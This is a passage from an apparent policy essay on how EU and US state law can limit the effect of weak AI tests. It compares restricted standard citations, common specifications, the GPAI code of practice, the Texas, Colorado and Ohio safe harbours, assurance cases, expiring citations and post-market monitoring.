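Lock-in can also occur without an official test. Researchers kept using a popular test of toxic language after it could no longer tell new models apart, though no law required them to. If the EU waits, providers and their customers may settle on whichever benchmark a large company made famous. JTC 21 has its faults, but unlike most benchmark designers, it includes consumer groups and trade unions and must hold a public enquiry.

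The most important argument for adopting a rough test early is that tests improve through use, as thermometers and boiler rules did. If this is also true of AI tests, waiting for a better one will delay it. Suppose that researchers need five years to produce the better test without a common rough test, instead of three. Waiting then yields 125, and early adoption is the better choice even if replacement is only 29% likely. If the better test would never be developed without the rough one, waiting yields nothing and early adoption is clearly better.

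How much researchers learn from a widely used test depends on what providers record. Researchers will learn very little if a thousand providers each run the test and keep only the pass certificate, and much more if the providers record item-by-item results. Most of this learning comes from running a common test, and much less comes from the presumption that a system which passes is lawful.

Regulators can also prepare a replacement before they need it by running the old and new methods side by side on the same products. The European Commission's *EU moves to more ethical sunscreen testing* (2026) describes such a comparison between a laboratory test of sun protection and the older test on human volunteers, in which the laboratory test proved reliable. For AI, such a comparison would be easy because a laboratory can run a second test on the same software as soon as the first has finished.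 Providers would also learn how their products would fare under the new method, which might reduce some of the opposition and would show where the rest came from.

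## Legal designs that limit the effect of a weak test

A weak test does less damage if passing it gives a company less legal protection, or if the company must also supply other evidence. The EU already has ways to do this, American states have tried others, and researchers have proposed several more.

### Citing a standard without its weak part

The Commission can cite a standard with a restriction, which withholds the presumption of conformity from the part it does not trust. It did this in January 2025 with EN 18031, the cybersecurity standards for radio equipment such as routers and smart toys. The standards allowed products that let users go without a password, so the Commission withheld the presumption from those products. It also judged the criteria for secure software updates insufficient for equipment that handles money. Manufacturers could still use the rest of the standards, but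 needed a notified body if a restriction affected their product.

The Commission is therefore willing to reject part of a standard on technical grounds, though a missing password is much easier to recognise than an invalid robustness test.

Restrictions are especially useful for biometric AI systems because of Article 43(1) of the AI Act. If the Commission restricts part of a standard, a notified body must assess that part and no other. This would bring back outside examination where the measurement is weakest. In the other listed areas, the provider would lose the presumption for the restricted part and have to prove compliance itself. Restrictions burden providers with good systems too, and they do not supply a better test.

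### Rules written by the Commission

If the standards bodies do not produce a suitable standard, the Commission can write common specifications, which give the same presumption as a cited standard. *Article 41*, which the European Commission reproduces online, sets two conditions. First, the Commission must have requested a standard, and the standards bodies must have refused, missed the deadline, or produced standards that neglect fundamental rights or depart from the request. Second, the Commission must have cited no standard for the relevant requirements and expect to cite none within a reasonable period.

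CEN and CENELEC missed their deadline in August 2025, so the Commission can meet the first condition. The second is debatable for accuracy and robustness, because JTC 21 is still working on a draft.

The second condition also prevents the Commission from using a common specification to fix a weak standard it has already cited, unless it first withdraws or restricts the citation. Once the Commission cites a standard, it must repeal any common specification on the same requirements, even if the specification contains the better test.

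Common specifications should be easier to correct than standards. If a member state explains in detail why a specification falls short, the Commission can amend the text itself instead of waiting for a committee to produce a new edition. But common specifications are harder to avoid, because a provider that departs from one must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. This is difficult when nobody agrees how to compare two robustness tests. A poor test in a common specification could therefore discourage providers from using better methods more than the same test in a voluntary standard would.

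The EU already uses common specifications for some medical tests. Its 2022 rules for HIV screening tests require a new test to detect all of several hundred known positive samples and to give a negative result for at least 99.5% of uninfected blood donors. Such pass marks are possible because laboratories can establish who is infected.

The AI Act's recitals describe common specifications as an "exceptional fall back solution" (European Union, 2024). MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* reports that Commission officials told lawmakers they were not considering any at the time. The shortage of technical experts that delayed JTC 21 would probably affect the Commission's drafting too.

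### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Independent experts wrote a code of practice for these models that covers transparency, copyright and safety, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Most large Western developers signed it, though Meta refused.

Under Article 53(4), a developer may rely on the code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. But the Digital Omnibus states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and do not give a presumption of conformity.

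Suppose a developer tests whether its model can help with cyberattacks and finds no serious risk, but outside researchers then show that the test was too weak. Under a presumption of conformity, the Commission would have to prove that the model broke the law. If the developer relies on the code instead, its test is only evidence, and the Commission can reject it and ask for better evidence. The weak test might also breach the code, which requires valid evaluations.

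The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal legal act. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. This should make the code easier to change as evaluation methods improve.

Limited protection suits the code because much of it concerns organisation, and a developer could meet such requirements and still release a dangerous model. For example, one commitment requires developers to assign four responsibilities for risk (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance), according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). Developers must also give the people responsible enough money, staff and computing power.

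The drawback is legal uncertainty for developers, though most of them signed the code anyway. One reason may be that the Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets fines. A more serious worry is that officials might trust signatories so much that the code works like a presumption of conformity anyway. There is little evidence on this yet, but signing the code did not stop the Commission from questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* reported in November 2026 (Uuk, 2026).

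### Texas and the NIST framework

A Texas law in force since January 2026 bans certain intentional misuses of AI, such as developing a system to discriminate unlawfully. Only the state's attorney general can sue under it. The law firm Baker Botts lists substantial compliance with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as one of the law's safe harbours.

Under the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile, a supplement to its AI Risk Management Framework, or with another recognised framework. A company that follows such a framework but first learns of the violation from the attorney general cannot use this defence.

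A company can also escape liability without a framework if it discovers the violation through testing or a complaint. This defence does not require the company to fix the problem, although a separate rule prevents the attorney general from suing if the company does so within 60 days. Texas also presumes that every company used reasonable care, which gives some protection even to a company that has tested nothing and offered no evidence.

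Still, the defence usefully rewards companies for looking for problems, which they might otherwise avoid for fear of creating evidence against themselves. It also refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's profile, so a new edition applies immediately, whereas an EU citation refers to one dated edition.

Following NIST's framework proves little about a system's performance. NIST asks organisations to choose metrics, show that their systems are valid and reliable, and document the risks they cannot measure. The framework sets no pass marks, and each organisation decides how much risk to accept. An employer could follow it carefully, find that its recruitment tool rejects 40% of suitable applicants, and decide that this rate is acceptable.

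This is reasonable evidence that the employer took care, because care depends on what the employer did, but it is poor evidence of a result such as an "appropriate level of accuracy".

### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's first AI law required more evidence from companies. *Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024) required them to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by high-risk systems. In a case brought by the attorney general, the court would presume that a company had taken such care if it had performed the act's other duties. For example, companies that used these systems had to assess the systems' impact every year and run a risk programme that was reasonable in light of NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent.

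The act also included an affirmative defence, for which a company had to prove that it had discovered and cured the violation and otherwise complied with a recognised framework. Texas does not require a cure for its defence.

Neither protection was used, because Colorado replaced the act before it took effect. Legislators had already postponed it to June 2026. The AI company xAI challenged it in court, and the US Justice Department intervened. In April 2026 a court order paused enforcement with the attorney general's agreement, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*. The governor signed the new law on 14 May.

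From January 2027, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) will require notices and technical documentation, and let people ask for human review of decisions that go against them. It drops the duty of care, the impact assessments and the affirmative defences. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) argues that companies need defences less when their duties are clear.

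Under Colorado's new duties, an inspector can easily check whether a company sent a notice, without a technical standard or a presumption of conformity. These duties are close to what the EU's 1985 resolution called for, which was requirements precise enough to apply without a standard. But Colorado achieved this by dropping the duty that was hard to measure, leaving ordinary discrimination law to determine whether a system discriminates.

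### Ohio's defence for data security

Since 2018, Ohio has offered companies a defence against some lawsuits claiming that poor security caused a data breach. To use it, a company must have a written security programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework. If the framework changes, the company has a year to conform to the new version.

Such a defence gives companies a reason to adopt a framework whether or not the framework works. Suppose a company has a 4% chance each year of a breach that would cost its customers $1 million. The expected loss is $40,000 a year, of which the company expects to pay $10,000 after lawsuits. If a security programme costs $8,000 a year and gives the company a complete defence, adopting it saves the company $2,000 a year even if it prevents no breaches.

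| Expected yearly amounts | No programme | Programme halves the risk | Programme does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's costs | $10,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Customers' losses without compensation | $30,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |

The company saves $2,000 by adopting the programme, whether or not it works. Customers are better off if it works, even though they lose their compensation, and worse off if it does nothing. Without the defence, the company would not buy even a programme that works, because it would pay $8,000 for it and another $5,000 in expected claims.

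The case for Ohio's law therefore depends on how much its frameworks reduce breaches. There seems to be no good study of whether the law led companies to improve their security or made breaches rarer. Other states, including Utah and Connecticut, have adopted similar laws, but that isn't evidence that the laws improve security.

### Certification by private verifiers

SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify AI systems. Developers of certified systems would get some protection against lawsuits over injuries. These organisations could change their tests as soon as researchers found better ones. They would also assess each system independently of its developer, which the AI Act does not require for most listed uses.

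Developers would have to pay for certification, and the state would have to supervise the verifiers who issue it. The main objection is that developers choose their verifier and may prefer a lenient one. Verifiers, like regulators, also have no validated test of robustness. The legal protection from certification should therefore be weaker where the tests are weaker, and the state should be able to withdraw approval from verifiers whose certified systems often fail in use.

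Europe's experience with breast implants suggests that a certificate for an AI developer's procedures could be uninformative about the system the developer sells. In 2010, French authorities found that the company Poly Implant Prothèse had filled implants with cheap industrial silicone, although a notified body had certified its quality system. The Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that the notified body had no general duty to examine the implants or make surprise visits, though it had to act on signs of trouble.

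### Presuming the process but not the result

A cited standard could give a presumption that the provider chose, measured and declared the AI system's accuracy properly, but not that the accuracy is high enough. This would need no new legislation, because JTC 21 could leave Article 15(1), the duty to reach an appropriate level, out of Annex Z.

This would leave providers least certain about the question they care about most. It could also be expensive for makers of regulated products, because those who could otherwise assess their own products would need a notified body if no standard or common specification covered Article 15(1). The EU's Omnibus makes this somewhat easier by letting suitable notified bodies for other products assess AI too, as long as they apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

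The citation of EN 18286, the standard on providers' procedures, is the closest trial so far, but it is too recent to show whether companies value this kind of presumption.

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, researchers at Oxford, proposed in 2024 that standards prescribe minimum testing, documentation and public reporting, so that providers have to disclose the value judgements in their systems. The provider of a melanoma detector, for example, would publish how many cancers the detector misses and how many false alarms it raises, and would explain the trade-off it made between the two. A clinic could then decide whether that trade-off suits its patients.

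This puts the decision closer to the people it affects, but a small clinic may not have the expertise to make it, and patients or job applicants may still have no say. New York's law on hiring tools was a partial trial of disclosure, and its weak results suggest that someone must also have a duty to act on what companies publish.

### Layered standards with an open repository

Tamponi and colleagues propose adding field-specific standards to the general ones. The general standards would set shared terms and principles, while field-specific standards, such as those for healthcare, would list the changes a system may face, their causes and suitable tests.

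A comparison of two medical studies shows why a general standard may not be enough. Both studies used neural networks to detect disease in images. In the kidney cancer study, researchers ran six kinds of deliberate attack on the system, each at three strengths. In the tuberculosis study, they trained a system on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on X-rays from the United States. A system could do well in one of these tests and badly in the other.

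The standards bodies would also maintain a repository of recommended methods and benchmarks, with their known limits. Providers could propose new methods as soon as they have them and report their experience, so the committee would learn which parts of a standard need revision.

Providers' contributions to the repository would be "only informative", so using one would not give a presumption of conformity. This limits the harm from a bad suggestion, but a provider that adopts a better method would still have to defend it to the authorities. If a standard instead gave legal force to whatever the repository contained, the content could change after the Commission had assessed and cited the standard. Providers might then propose methods that make their own products look better.

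The repository would need permanent staff, and the additional standards would need experts whom JTC 21 already struggles to find. Tamponi and colleagues report no trial. They point to a similar OECD catalogue but note that it is out of date and not designed to match methods to particular uses. Keeping a collection of methods current is probably much harder than assembling it.

### Assurance cases

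An assurance case is a structured argument that links each claim about a system to evidence. Bisconti and Galisai want providers to maintain one throughout a system's life and to state the risks that remain. For a tool that shortlists nurses, part of the case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The score predicts how well nurses do the job | Performance reviews of 400 nurses hired with the tool | Nothing on rejected applicants |
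| The test cases resemble real applicants | Comparison of ages, languages and qualifications | Few applicants trained abroad |
| Accuracy stays stable after sale | Monthly checks at three hospitals | No small hospitals |

A single accuracy score would hide these gaps. In an assurance case, an assessor can dispute one claim without rejecting the rest, and a provider can replace one test without starting again.

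Under the proposal, the provider updates the case whenever it retrains the model, changes the data or finds that the conditions of use have shifted. It decides in advance which changes require a new evaluation. It also lists the functions it has not yet tested, with a schedule for testing them. If nobody knows the right threshold, a standard could require the provider to release the system in stages and watch for early signs of harm.

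Bisconti and Galisai acknowledge that repeating a full evaluation after every change may cost too much. Assessors would also need a shared template and vocabulary, which would take time to develop across many products. Bisconti and Galisai report no trial of their scheme for AI.

Other industries have long used safety cases, a similar document. Britain required them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988. But a safety case can also give false confidence to the people who write it. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that its safety case had missed serious dangers, largely because the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

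An AI provider could make the same mistake, especially if it assesses its own system. An assurance case is therefore most useful when someone outside the company is paid to look for flaws in it. If a cited standard required an assurance case, the presumption should cover only the claims that the evidence supports.

### Citations that expire

At present, a standard's citation continues until the Commission acts. The Commission could instead cite a standard for a fixed period, after which the presumption would end unless those who wanted to keep the test showed that it was still good enough.

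The ten-year model from the discussion of lock-in illustrates the benefit of letting a citation expire. In that model, a rough test is worth 10 a year, a better one worth 25 a year appears after three years, and switching brings a one-time loss of 20. Suppose the committee has a 50% chance of replacing the rough test promptly and otherwise never replaces it. Early adoption is then worth 142.5 on average, compared with 175 for waiting. If the citation expires after five years and everyone then switches, the average rises to 170. If it expires after four years, the average rises to 177.5, which makes early adoption better than waiting.

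The main objection to letting a citation expire is that no better test may exist by then. The Commission would have to remove the presumption from good products as well as bad ones, or renew a test it distrusts. Frequent reviews would also take up experts' time, so short periods make most sense for immature measurements and are unnecessary for established ones such as the small-parts cylinder for toys.

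The EU approves active substances in pesticides for a limited period, but the Commission can extend an approval if the new assessment is late. It did this for the weedkiller glyphosate in 2022, then renewed the approval for ten years in 2023. An expiry date for an AI test could similarly lead to repeated extensions unless someone had the money and data to assess the test in time.

### Checking test results against use

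Providers could supply the data for such an assessment as a condition of keeping the presumption. Each would report, in a common format, how its system performed in the official test and how it performs in use. If systems with high scores did no better in use than systems with low ones, the Commission would have evidence that the test was invalid. The EU already collects similar data from fuel meters in cars.

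The EU's original AI Act required the Commission to adopt a common template for providers' monitoring plans. The Omnibus has since replaced this requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, to give providers more flexibility. This flexibility is sensible because the plans have to suit many kinds of product, but it will make results from different providers harder to compare.

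The Omnibus also allows companies that use high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do this only if other data would be insufficient, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. An employer could therefore check whether a tool that passed a bias test treats real applicants equally, although the law does not require this check.

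Colorado's 2024 act would have gone further by requiring companies that used high-risk systems to check at least once a year that the systems were not causing discrimination. Developers who discovered such discrimination, or received a credible report of it, would have had to tell the attorney general and their customers within 90 days. This would have been a useful trial, but Colorado repealed the whole act.

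Monitoring is expensive, and some results take years to appear. Companies may also record fewer problems if each one could make them lose the presumption. A regulator could reduce this risk by checking some systems itself and by using the reports mainly to judge the test rather than to punish companies that report honestly.
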